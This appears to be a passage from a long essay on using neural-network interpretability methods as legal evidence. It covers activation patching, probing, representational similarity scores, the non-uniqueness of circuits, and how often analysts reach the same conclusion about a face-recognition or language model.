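To test whether these nine components, the circuit, were sufficient, the researchers ran the network on an original recording but gave the circuit the activations from the version with altered speeds. The score was about 0.90, or 91% of the full network's. To test necessity, they gave the altered activations to the other nine components, and the score fell to about −2.5. A network that ignored the change in speed would score roughly −2, so the other nine contributed almost nothing to the response. As a control, the researchers patched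 the circuit with activations from a random moment of the recordings. This lowered the score by 3.05, compared with 0.09 for the matching activations, so the circuit's success depended on receiving the right information.

The nine components outside the circuit still contained some information about speed. A linear probe predicted the markers' speeds from them with an R² of 0.35, compared with 0.77 for the circuit. An expert who relied on probes alone might have concluded that both halves of the network take part in the calculation.

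Chen and colleagues went further and investigated how the network obtains the speed. An attention head's pattern determines how much weight each moment gets, and its content is the information it passes on. Patching only the patterns of the circuit's heads lowered the score by 0.35, while patching only the content lowered it by 1.31. They suggest that the network finds speed by comparing positions at different moments, and that it adjusts the gap between those moments to how fast the person is moving. This is plausible, and roughly how one would calculate speed by hand.

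But this does not show that the network implements the Doppler formula f = 2v/λ, where f is the frequency shift, v the speed and λ the radar's wavelength. Showing that would require finding a part of the network that represents v and a later part that represents f, then swapping v between recordings and checking that f changes as the formula predicts. All the data also came from one type of radar, so λ never varied and the network did not need to represent it. At most, the network multiplies v by a constant.

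The network is also small, with 3.2 million weights, and the law is very simple. Half of the components is still a large share, and would not help a jury much in a face recognition network with hundreds of components. The researchers changed the speed of the whole body by the same factor, so they did not test whether the network would respond correctly if only an arm moved faster. Averaging the frequencies would also hide some mistakes of this kind.

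### Collateral damage

An intervention on one quantity can also affect others. Suppose an expert erases information about nose width from a face network and its accuracy falls. Nose width is correlated with sex, so the erasure may also have removed much of the information about sex, and that loss alone may explain the drop in accuracy.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this problem in the language model BERT. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy" and not with "keys". After intervening on the model's representation of whether the subject is singular or plural, they used separately trained probes to check two things. Completeness is how thoroughly the intervention changed the information about "boy". Selectivity is how well it preserved the information about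 "keys". (This is not the same as Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) They combined the two in a single score:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero. One with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

Every method Canby and colleagues tested gained on one measure at the expense of the other, and none was reliable at every layer. Erasure was far less reliable than edits that changed the information to a different value, such as from singular to plural. This favours patching over erasure in court, although patching a whole component also copies everything else in that component. They also found that more reliable interventions had larger effects on the model's answers, so a small effect may mean that the intervention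 was poor rather than that the network makes little use of the quantity.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that stronger interventions may remove the target more completely but also cause more collateral damage, which makes it hard to tell why the output changed. An expert can at least measure the damage by probing for correlated quantities before and after the intervention.

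### Activations that never occur naturally

Patching mixes activations from two inputs, and the mixture may be one that no real input would produce. Suppose that real inputs always produce activations within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), and that two of them produce (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first number from the first point and the second number from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. The network's behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it behaves on real photographs.

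Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three popular methods, including distributed alignment search, all moved activations away from their natural range. They built a small network to show how this can mislead. The network adds up three units and outputs class A if the total is above zero. Real class A inputs activate either the first unit or the second, never the third. The researchers took a class B input and added the average difference between the two classes to its activations. The total rose to 0.5, the same as for some real class A inputs, so the patch seemed to work, but the entire increase came from the third unit. When they moved the patched activations to the nearest point between real class A examples, the total returned to zero.

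Unnatural activations do not change the output if the unusual part has no effect on the later layers. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to distributed alignment search for combinations that took activations far from natural ones. In a language model with seven billion weights, this brought the patched activations closer to normal without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. They warn that the penalty reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway. They also recommend testing a patch in different contexts, because one that seems harmless in one context may change the answer in another.

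### Backup pathways

The opposite error is also possible, because a network can use a component and still give the right answer without it. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that when they disabled some components of large language models, later components that were normally inactive took over. An expert who disables such a component and sees no change might wrongly testify that the network doesn't use it.

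Aswal and colleagues found that one variant of Coconut, trained with its lessons partly out of order, used its latent thoughts even though it did better without them. It solved 30.8% of arithmetic problems with the thoughts and 39.1% when the researchers removed them. But when they ran the model on a different problem and patched in the thoughts from the original one, its output moved a long way back towards its answer to the original problem.

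Patching can reveal that a network uses a quantity when ablation misses it, because patching leaves the component working and changes only the value it holds. Patching can still fail if another part of the network holds a second copy of the quantity. In that case the expert has to find both copies and patch them at the same time.

### The subspace illusion

Distributed alignment search and similar methods patch a combination of activations, known as a subspace, instead of whole units. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can make a network appear to use a combination that plays no part in its normal operation. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three middle units:

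h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The output does not depend on h1. It would change if h2 changed, but h2 is zero for every input. The signal passes through h3.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). Patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Suppose the expert instead patches the sum h1 + h2 and leaves the difference h1 − h2 and the third unit unchanged. The sum rises from 1 to 5 while the difference stays at 1, so h1 becomes 3 and h2 becomes 2. The activations are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

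The patch worked perfectly, but only because it set h2 to 2, a value that h2 never has in normal use. It took information from h1, which does not affect the output, and used it to activate h2, which normally does nothing. An expert who missed this might conclude that the network reads x from h1 + h2.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model's task was to complete a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to somebody. The correct last word is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to look for a combination of activations that holds the order of the names, in a layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. Patching the combination reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, although patching the entire layer did not reduce it. When they removed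 the part of the combination that cannot affect later layers, the effect fell to 13.5%. They also found a combination in the model's main stream of activations, which carries information between layers. Patching this one had an effect of 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference, and removing the same kind of part lowered the effect only to 127.5%.

Some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They regard such results as facts about how networks arrange information. The copying network's output can also be written as (h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2) + h3, which for any real input is x − x + x. On this description, the sum does feed the output, and the difference cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of description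 is arbitrary in the toy network, but they find it implausible that real networks contain so many pairs of signals that cancel exactly.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions is faulty because even h3, the obviously correct unit, fails it. They calculate that patching h3 gives an output of 5, but that removing the part of it that cannot affect the output reduces this to 1.8. The 1.8 depends on patching at reduced strength. The removal leaves the combination 2 × h2 + h3, which is the output itself, so patching it at full strength always gives 5. The same happens when starting from the misleading combination h1 + h2. The test therefore does not distinguish the good patch from the bad one in this network, and Wu and colleagues are right to distrust it here, though not quite for the reason they give.

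Their criticism of the GPT-2 result is more practical. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that the preference measure can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure halves even though almost nothing has changed. This is true, but GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Reducing the logarithm of those odds by 46.7% lowers them to between 6 and 7 to 1, so the patch clearly had an effect even though it rarely changed the answer.

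Both sides of the disagreement over the word "illusion" accept that a patch can succeed by giving a unit a value it never has in ordinary use. That fact matters more than the disagreement when the legal question is what a product does in ordinary use. The opposing party can check for such values by comparing the patched activations with natural ones. It should also be suspicious if patching a small part of a layer has a large effect but patching the whole layer has none.

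### From an intervention to a legal claim

To show that a face network uses the distance between the eyes, an expert could find a combination of activations that encodes this distance and patch it from a face with wide-set eyes into one with close-set eyes. The resulting signature should match the one the network produces for the second face after an artist has moved its eyes apart. The expert can fairly say that the network uses the distance for faces like those tested if the signatures match, the patched activations stay within their normal range, and patches from random faces do not have the same effect. This is roughly what Judge Donato's reading of BIPA seems to require. The test would not show how much the distance contributes to recognition.

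Facebook's narrower reading requires evidence that the network implements an express measurement. The expert would also have to find the parts that represent the positions of the left and right eyes, and show that swapping either position changes the computed distance correctly. A high score on many of these swaps, using faces that played no role in finding the parts, would support a claim that the network approximately follows this procedure.

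A negative result applies only to the parts and methods that the expert tried. Wu and colleagues tested each attention head in one layer of GPT-2 for the order of the names, and interchange intervention accuracy was about 0% for every head. Accuracy was about 48% when they patched the combined output of the heads and about 70% when they patched the output of the whole layer. A company's expert who tested only one head at a time could truthfully report that no head held the information.

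A failed swap is better evidence against *implements* than against *uses*, because an exact match between algorithm and network allows no failures. But it rules out only one way of assigning the algorithm's variables to the network's parts, and another might succeed. No assignment can succeed in the second lending network, because its middle layer does not contain the sum of the incomes. Incomes of 2 and 3 with a threshold of 6 produce exactly the same activations there as incomes of 3 and 3 with a threshold of 7, although the sums are different. Such a proof will rarely be possible for a face network, because its early layers usually retain most of the photograph.

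## Comparing a network with a reference system

A plaintiff who cannot show directly that a network measures faces might compare it with a system that does. Suppose the maker of an older face recognition program, system A, admits that the program measures distances between facial landmarks. The plaintiff's expert runs A and the defendant's network, system B, on the same photographs and finds that faces with similar measurements in A also have similar activations in B. The expert concludes that B measures faces too.

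This argument needs less preparation than a probe or an intervention. The expert has to record what both systems produce but doesn't have to measure faces or alter either system. The two systems can have entirely different designs and different numbers of activations.

### Two ways to score similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method from neuroscience for comparing brains with each other or with computer models. It has four steps:

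1. Run both systems on the same inputs and record their activations.
2. For every pair of inputs, calculate how far apart the two sets of activations are in system A, and put the results in a table.
3. Make the same table for system B.
4. Correlate the two tables. A score of 1 means that they match perfectly, apart from scale.

The expert has to choose a layer, a measure of distance and a type of correlation, and each choice can change the score.

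The other common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, applied to neural networks. Let X be a table with one row for each photograph and one column for each of system A's activations, and let Y be the same for system B. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, the linear version is:

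CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

YᵀX is a table of how strongly each activation in B varies with each activation in A. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. If each system has only one activation, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two activations. Reordering a network's units or multiplying all their activations by the same number doesn't change CKA.

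### Four faces

Suppose system A measures jaw width, and system B scores stubble darkness from 0 to 100. The expert tests both systems on two women and two men.

| Face | Jaw width in mm (A) | Stubble score (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (woman) | 100 | 10 |
| 2 (woman) | 104 | 18 |
| 3 (man) | 116 | 52 |
| 4 (man) | 120 | 60 |

The distance tables contain the differences between each pair of faces.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
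|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 16 | 42 |
| 1 and 4 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 and 3 | 12 | 34 |
| 2 and 4 | 16 | 42 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns of distances is 0.99 and CKA is 0.997, even though B does not measure the jaw. The scores are high because these men have both wider jaws and darker stubble than these women.

Replacing faces 2 and 3 with a woman who has a wide jaw (118 mm, stubble score 12) and a man who has a narrow one (102 mm, stubble score 58) lowers the RSA correlation to −0.49 and CKA to 0.02, although neither system has changed. An expert for either side could therefore get the answer that side wants by choosing suitable faces.

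Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, produced the same two effects in real networks. They trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships, and another on copies in which the position of a single added pixel indicated the category. The second network relied on the pixel and did little better than chance without it. They placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the first network's representations also had pixels far apart in the image. On photographs with these pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as for two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when they used other pixel positions or photographs without the pixels.

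The researchers chose the pixel positions to produce this effect, and nobody would build a face recogniser that works this way. They reply that ordinary pictures contain similar coincidences, because dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture. This seems at least as true of faces, where age, sex and ancestry each affect bone structure, skin and hair.

### Face networks that agree with one another

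Different face recognition networks arrange faces in similar ways. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) compared ten of them in *Canonical Face Embeddings*. The networks differed in design, training photographs or training method. For each of the 90 possible pairings of a source network with a target network, they used 11,856 photographs to fit a linear map from the source's embeddings to approximations of the target's. They then tested whether the translated embedding of one set of photographs matched the target's own embedding of another set showing the same person.

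With false matches kept to 1%, the networks on their own accepted 96% of true matches on average, compared with 95% when the embeddings were translated. The figure was still 91% when the map could only rotate the embeddings, not stretch them. Many of these rotations worked almost as well when fitted to only 256 photographs. The collection contained about 3,500 people, so these maps could not have succeeded by memorising everyone in it, and the networks must represent largely the same pairs of strangers as similar.

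However, one of the most accurate networks, trained using a random tenth of the identities at each step, translated poorly to some of the weaker ones. McNeely-White and colleagues still concluded that the networks approximate a single "canonical" arrangement of faces, and that the task of recognising people largely determines this arrangement.

If they are right about the task, the plaintiff's argument is weaker. Training rewards every face network for the same result, and networks that reach it in different ways can still end up with similar arrangements, particularly if their cues are correlated. Agreement among the ten networks also doesn't show what any of them measures, because none of them had an admitted method, as system A does.

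The linear maps support a more limited inference. Suppose a linear probe can read nose width from network A's embeddings, and a linear map turns network B's embeddings into good copies of A's. If applying the map and then the probe recovers nose width from B, that would show that B encodes it. The expert would have to check this against measured noses, because the map could preserve almost everything needed to recognise people and still lose nose width. With those measurements, the expert could instead have trained a probe on B directly.

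The study is more useful on whether a face signature can identify someone, which became the main issue in *Zellmer*. Two participants in a US defence research programme gave McNeely-White and colleagues embeddings labelled only with random codes, which indicated when two embeddings came from the same image. The researchers fitted maps between the two sets and matched faces they had never seen, without access to either network. Someone with an embedding from one system could convert it for use in another that has a database of names, provided that they first had a few hundred faces embedded by both systems. This would not have helped identify Zellmer from his signature, which Facebook deleted, but it is evidence against the idea that an embedding is anonymous because only one company's software can read it.

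### Different training, equally good matches

People's judgements of facial similarity are another possible reference. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, asked 864 people to rank pairs of faces by how different they looked, and compared the rankings with six networks. All six had the same design but different training:

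- two learned to recognise people, one from real photographs and one from computer-generated faces;
- two learned to compress and reconstruct images of faces, again real or computer-generated;
- one learned to work out the 3D shape, colouring, pose and lighting that had produced a computer-generated face;
- one learned to sort general photographs into categories of objects.

On randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front, no network matched people's rankings significantly better than any other. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is partly because faces that differ more in overall shape also tend to differ more in colour and fine texture. They then searched for pairs of faces on which the networks' predictions disagreed. These pairs did separate the networks, but which network did best still depended on the kind of face. With all the experiments combined, three networks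 tied for first place: the one that worked out 3D shape, the one that recognised people from real photographs, and the one that classified objects.

The network that worked out 3D shape is close to an admitted system A, because it was trained to output 199 numbers that describe the shape of a face. The object network was not trained to do this, yet it matched human judgements about as well, so a good match with people is poor evidence that a network measures shape. Two networks that match people equally well also need not resemble each other, since two distance tables can each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third and no correlation with one another.

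Deliberately searching for disagreement is a good way to correct for badly chosen test faces. If an expert suspects that a network responds to jaw width and the other side says it responds to stubble, the test should include many wide-jawed people without stubble and narrow-jawed people with it.

### Too few photographs and unusual ones

CKA can be high even when two sets of data are unrelated. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, generated two independent sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples and 8,192 activations per sample, and got a score of 0.976. For such data the score is roughly d/(d + n), where d is the number of activations and n is the number of samples. Two unrelated sets of 512-number embeddings for 200 faces would therefore score about 0.72. A corrected version of CKA reduced the score from 0.976 to 0.001, so an expert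 should use that version or test far more photographs than there are activations.

A few unusual inputs can have the opposite effect, because CKA adds up squares and one face very far from the others can dominate the total. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared a network's activations for 10,000 images with a copy in which they had moved one image's activations. Moving them far enough made the score collapse, although the other 9,999 were identical. They also moved the activations of a whole category in a direction that did not affect how easily a classifier could separate the categories. The score fell to almost zero, yet one classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy.

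A developer can even choose the scores in advance. Davari and colleagues retrained an image network so that a chart of the CKA scores between its layers looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot. Its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. A company that expected this kind of evidence could train a product to score as unlike any reference system. Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures, which would help with some of these problems but not with correlated features. RSA and CKA gave the same wrong answer in the example with four faces.

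### Same function, different arrangement

A deeper problem is that a network's function does not determine how its activations are arranged. Suppose a hidden layer contains two units, one for jaw width and one for stubble, and the output is a weighted sum of them. Multiplying every weight leading into the jaw unit by 100 and dividing the weight leading out of it by 100 leaves the output unchanged for every face, but differences in jaw width now dominate the distances between the faces' activations. Rescaling the stubble unit instead would make stubble dominate. On the second group of four faces, the first version would match the jaw-measuring system almost perfectly and the second would have a correlation of about −0.49 with it, even though both versions give the same output for every face.

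Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full range of this freedom for linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute y = W₂W₁x. Any invertible matrix Q gives another network with the same output, because

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x, which can be arranged very differently. In a nonlinear network that reads handwritten digits, researchers altered the hidden activations for 1,024 images until a plot of them looked like two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before. Conversely, two networks with identical hidden layers can produce different outputs if one uses only the jaw unit and the other only the stubble unit.

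Ordinary training doesn't produce deliberately contrived patterns of similarity. Braun and colleagues found that when a linear network is as robust as possible to small random errors in its weights, the task and the data determine its table of similarities. Training methods that favour small weights push networks towards this robustness, which may be one reason why independently trained networks often resemble each other. RSA is a better guide to function under this condition, but an expert would have to show that both the network and the reference system meet it.

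These scores can miss a computation even in a normally trained network. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two unrelated properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. It got both right on new data, but in the last layer before the output, the simple property explained over 50% of the variation in the activations and the complicated one only about 5%. Under RSA, this network looked very similar to networks that computed only the simple property and very different from networks that computed only the complicated one. Networks trained separately on the same complicated property did not even look particularly similar to each other.

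A face network that measures geometry could therefore look unlike a reference system that also measures it. How likely this is depends partly on the network's design. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of image network to report the colour, texture and shape of objects. Both kinds learned colour most easily, but colour dominated the activations in one and shape in the other. A low similarity score is thus weak evidence for the defence.

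### Detecting copies

Similarity scores are better suited to detecting whether one network is a copy of another. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the language model Llama-2-7b with models derived from it and with unrelated models. The similarity score CKA averaged 0.96 for the derived models and 0.24 for the unrelated ones. It remained useful after heavy retraining, the removal of many weights, and the reordering of units, even though reordering makes a simple comparison of the weights fail.

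Tang and colleagues found a much smaller gap between related and unrelated models. They compared seven unrelated language models using the corrected score, and every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. Zhang and colleagues had treated anything below 0.5 as unrelated. One small model was more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to a version of itself trained to follow instructions (0.674). The two papers tested different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues propose instead comparing how activations change from layer to layer, which separated related from unrelated models better in their tests.

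A score near 1 on varied inputs, using the corrected version of CKA, would still be good evidence of copying or light alteration. This could matter in a BIPA case if a court had already found that one version of a company's face network scans geometry, and the company then released a slightly retrained version under a new name. A near-perfect match would make it hard for the company to argue that the new version works on different principles. The inference relies on common origin as well as similarity, so it does not extend to a network that another company trained independently.

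### Why comparison is weak evidence of a named computation

Probes and interventions target a quantity that the expert has named, whereas a similarity score combines everything that affects the activations into one number. The regulated quantity may affect that number a lot or not at all. A high score is therefore, at best, indirect evidence that a network encodes the quantity. It cannot show that the network uses the quantity, because later layers could ignore it without changing the score.

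Probes for emotions lack reliable labels, so an expert might instead compare the network that scores call-centre staff with software sold as an emotion recogniser. A network that goes straight from smiles to scores would probably arrange the staff's faces much as the emotion recogniser does, so the comparison would miss the European Commission's distinction between detecting a smile and inferring happiness.

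For face geometry, the expert has little reason to stop at a similarity score. Computing the score already requires recording the network's activations on a large set of photographs, which is most of the work of training a probe. The expert then only has to measure the faces.

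## Whether two analysts reach the same answer

Two careful experts can study the same network with the same tools and describe it differently without either making a mistake, because more than one description can pass every test that researchers currently apply.

### Many explanations for one network

For example, a network with four middle units can compute XOR, which means it outputs "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is on. Unit h1 adds the inputs, h2 is 1 only when both are on, h3 is 1 only when A alone is on, and h4 is 1 only when B alone is on. The network adds h1 − 2h2 to h3 + h4 and outputs "yes" if the total is above 0.5.

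| A | B | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h1 − 2h2 | h3 + h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either half of the sum gives the right answers on its own. An analyst who deletes h3 and h4 therefore reports that the network counts the inputs and checks whether both are on, while an analyst who deletes h1 and h2 reports that it looks for A alone or B alone.

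Suppose a law regulated any system that detects whether both inputs are on. The two reports would point to opposite conclusions about whether the law covers this network. It would, because unit h2 detects when both inputs are on, and setting h2 to 0 in that case changes the network's answer from "no" to "yes". The analyst who deleted h2 found a part of the network that is sufficient for the right answers but overlooked what the rest does.

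*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows how common such ambiguity is in small trained networks. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which was small enough to check every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they labelled the units of these circuits as logical steps, such as "A or B", each circuit allowed 536 consistent sets of labels on average. They also searched for parts of the network that matched either of two candidate algorithms with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

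Wider networks allowed more explanations. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. All of these networks are much smaller than commercial products. The problem might be less severe in those products, but nobody has shown that it is.

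The difficulty for a court is smaller than these counts suggest. Many of the explanations differ only in where they place the same steps, and the network computes XOR according to all 85 circuits. The ambiguity matters when a law names an intermediate step. Face geometry is such a step, because a face recogniser outputs an embedding or a match rather than a set of measurements.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Both circuits in the example above have two units, and the researchers doubt that one extra unit would be a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They also discuss a pragmatic alternative, accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. That may satisfy an engineer, but two explanations can be equally useful for control and still differ on whether the network computes the regulated quantity.

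### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for a quantity spread over many units. The expert uses a function called an alignment map to convert a layer's activations into new variables, swaps one variable's value between inputs, and converts the result back into activations. The usual method allows only linear maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the activations.

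Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if an expert may use any reversible map. Almost any network that performs a task then matches any algorithm that performs it, and every swap between inputs has the predicted result. The theorem has five conditions:

- It is possible to list the inputs, as it is for digital photographs.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
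- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order, with room to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with an algorithm that measures the width of a person's face and the distance between their eyes.

1. Every photograph produces different activations, so the activations identify the photograph. With a long enough table, someone could look up the face width from them, or anything else about the picture.
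2. Build a map whose new variables each identify the photograph by themselves. Call one of them "eye distance" and another "face width", and give each a table that lists the right value for every photograph.
3. Take the variables for Alice's photograph and replace "face width" with Bob's. No photograph produces this combination, so the builder of the map is free to decide which activations it stands for.
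4. Work out what the algorithm would answer for Alice's eye distance and Bob's face width. Choose activations that make the network give that answer.
5. Repeat this for every combination and every layer, without using the same activations twice, so that the map stays reversible.

Every swap now succeeds, but only because the builder worked out the answers in step 4. The network supplied little more than a different label for each photograph. The same steps work for an algorithm that compares skin texture and never measures a distance, so each side in a lawsuit could use them to support its case.

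The theorem does not cover networks that discard information, such as the earlier lending network, which had lost the sum of the incomes by its middle layer.

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used the task about Mary, John and the milk, in which a language model has to name the recipient. With flexible non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only for the fully trained model. In a simpler task, however, one of the three algorithms they tried stayed at about 50% with any kind of map, even flexible ones.

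The main test used new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When the researchers tested new names, the flexible map failed on the random model but still scored 100% on the trained model, where a linear map scored fairly well. The failure showed that the map for the random model had only memorised names. Testing a probe on new people can similarly show whether it has learned to recognise individuals.

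### The philosophical argument and a reply

Philosophers have also faced this problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the view that a physical system runs a program whenever someone can match its states to the program's states. On that view a rock runs every program, since someone can pair the states it passes through in a minute with the program's steps. David Chalmers replied that a system runs a program only if it has separate parts for the program's variables and those parts would affect one another as the program prescribes, even in situations that never arise.

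*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger version of the argument about rocks. Causal abstraction requires the network to respond to interventions as the algorithm does, so it includes the kind of causal test Chalmers wanted. The theorem shows that this test is still too easy to pass when the map is unrestricted.

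Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is contrived, because the map would let someone control the network as the algorithm describes. They add that this does not make the algorithm a good explanation, which must also predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a child decides whether two pairs of pictures match by checking whether the pictures in each pair are the same, the child should also succeed when the pictures show arrows instead of faces. A look-up table gives no basis for predicting what happens with pictures it doesn't contain.

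Their minimal sense of "implements" is too broad for a court to use. Under it, nearly every accurate face recogniser would implement an express measurement of the face, so Facebook's narrow reading of "scan" would exclude almost nothing.

In practice, analysts can respond by restricting which maps are allowed, stating the restriction before they run the test, and testing on new inputs. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which is reasonable because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums and can easily use whatever a weighted sum extracts. But this restriction can produce false negatives. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences of symbols in a form no linear map captures. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, which is the dilemma in their title.

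Stating the restriction in advance prevents an expert from trying ever more flexible maps until one gives the wanted answer, though it does not show that the restriction is the right one. Random networks are a useful check, as they are for probes. If a random network appears to measure faces equally well, the result probably comes from the map rather than the network.

### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

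The theorem concerns maps that few experts would choose. Mahale measured how much results vary when analysts make only choices that researchers have made in published work. Mahale wanted to find out whether two analysts would describe the same system in the same way in the technical file that the AI Act requires.

The system was GPT-2 small, and the task was again to name the recipient. The model has 32,491 connections between its components, and automated tools search these for a circuit that explains the behaviour. Mahale varied seven choices:

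- the method for scoring how much each connection matters (seven options);
- the kind of value that replaces a connection's normal signal (seven);
- the altered sentences that supply some of these values (four);
- the measure of how well the circuit performs (four);
- the rule that determines the circuit's size (three);
- the wording of the sentences (two);
- the random sample of sentences (five).

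These options make 18,480 complete specifications, since some replacement values do not need altered sentences. One of the scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the size rule. The other 7,561 produced a result.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of which layers contribute most (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). If two analysts each picked one of the 7,561 specifications at random, their statements would differ 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) described a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a sparse circuit in the late layers.

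The circuits in a typical pair also shared only 4% of their combined connections. Different circuits can still do the same job, so Mahale checked which sentences each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, hardly more than expected by chance given their accuracy, so they were not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

When the only choice fixed for both analysts was the performance measure, their statements still differed 59.4% of the time. Fixing any one of the other six choices instead left the rate above 70%.

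Circuit size made a larger difference. Removing size from the statement and comparing only circuits of the same size lowered the rate of disagreement to 27.1%. Random circuits of equal size differed 38.2% of the time under the same conditions, so the search tools did better than random selection. Without the adjustment for size, the random circuits had differed less often than the discovered ones, at 67.7% against 73.2%.

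Even the lower figure needs some care. If size stays in the statement but only circuits of equal size are compared, the rate is almost the same, 27.5%, but no single size has a rate near that. The rate was between 34% and 58% for each size up to 2,000 connections and zero for the two largest sizes, 5,000 and 10,000. The agreement among the largest circuits means little, because random circuits of those sizes also all produced a single statement.

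The disagreement among the smallest circuits may not mean much either. The circuits' accuracy ranged from about 51% to 95% and rose with size, and about a third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten connections. A competent analyst would be unlikely to accept a circuit that is right about half the time as the explanation of what the model does. The 73.2% therefore probably overstates how often two good analysts would disagree, though the disagreement rates for circuits of 1,000 and 2,000 connections are still high, at 51% and 57%.

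### A rule for filing

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether an explanation is stable enough to file. The analyst lists every defensible combination of choices, runs them all, and calculates the share of them that produce the most common statement. With a tolerance of 20%, this share must be at least 80%. In Mahale's study, the share was 41.1%.

The disagreement rate has a simple formula:

disagreement rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

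N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose that ten analyses of a face network ask which layers respond most to the distance between the eyes. Six say early, three say late and one says middle:

1 − (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 1 − 36/90 = 60%

The most common statement has a 60% share, so it fails the rule. If eight analysts had said "early" and two had said "late", it would pass, although the disagreement rate would still be 1 − 58/90, or 36%.

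An analyst can also manipulate the rule. If six out of ten votes are for the early layers, adding ten slight variations of the settings that produced those six would raise the share to 16 out of 20, which is enough to pass. Mahale's requirement to cite a source for every option makes this harder, but published methods are not spread evenly over all the reasonable ones. The mix can also change by accident. In Mahale's study, one of the four performance measures accounted for 52% of the results because the size rule rejected far more circuits under the other three.

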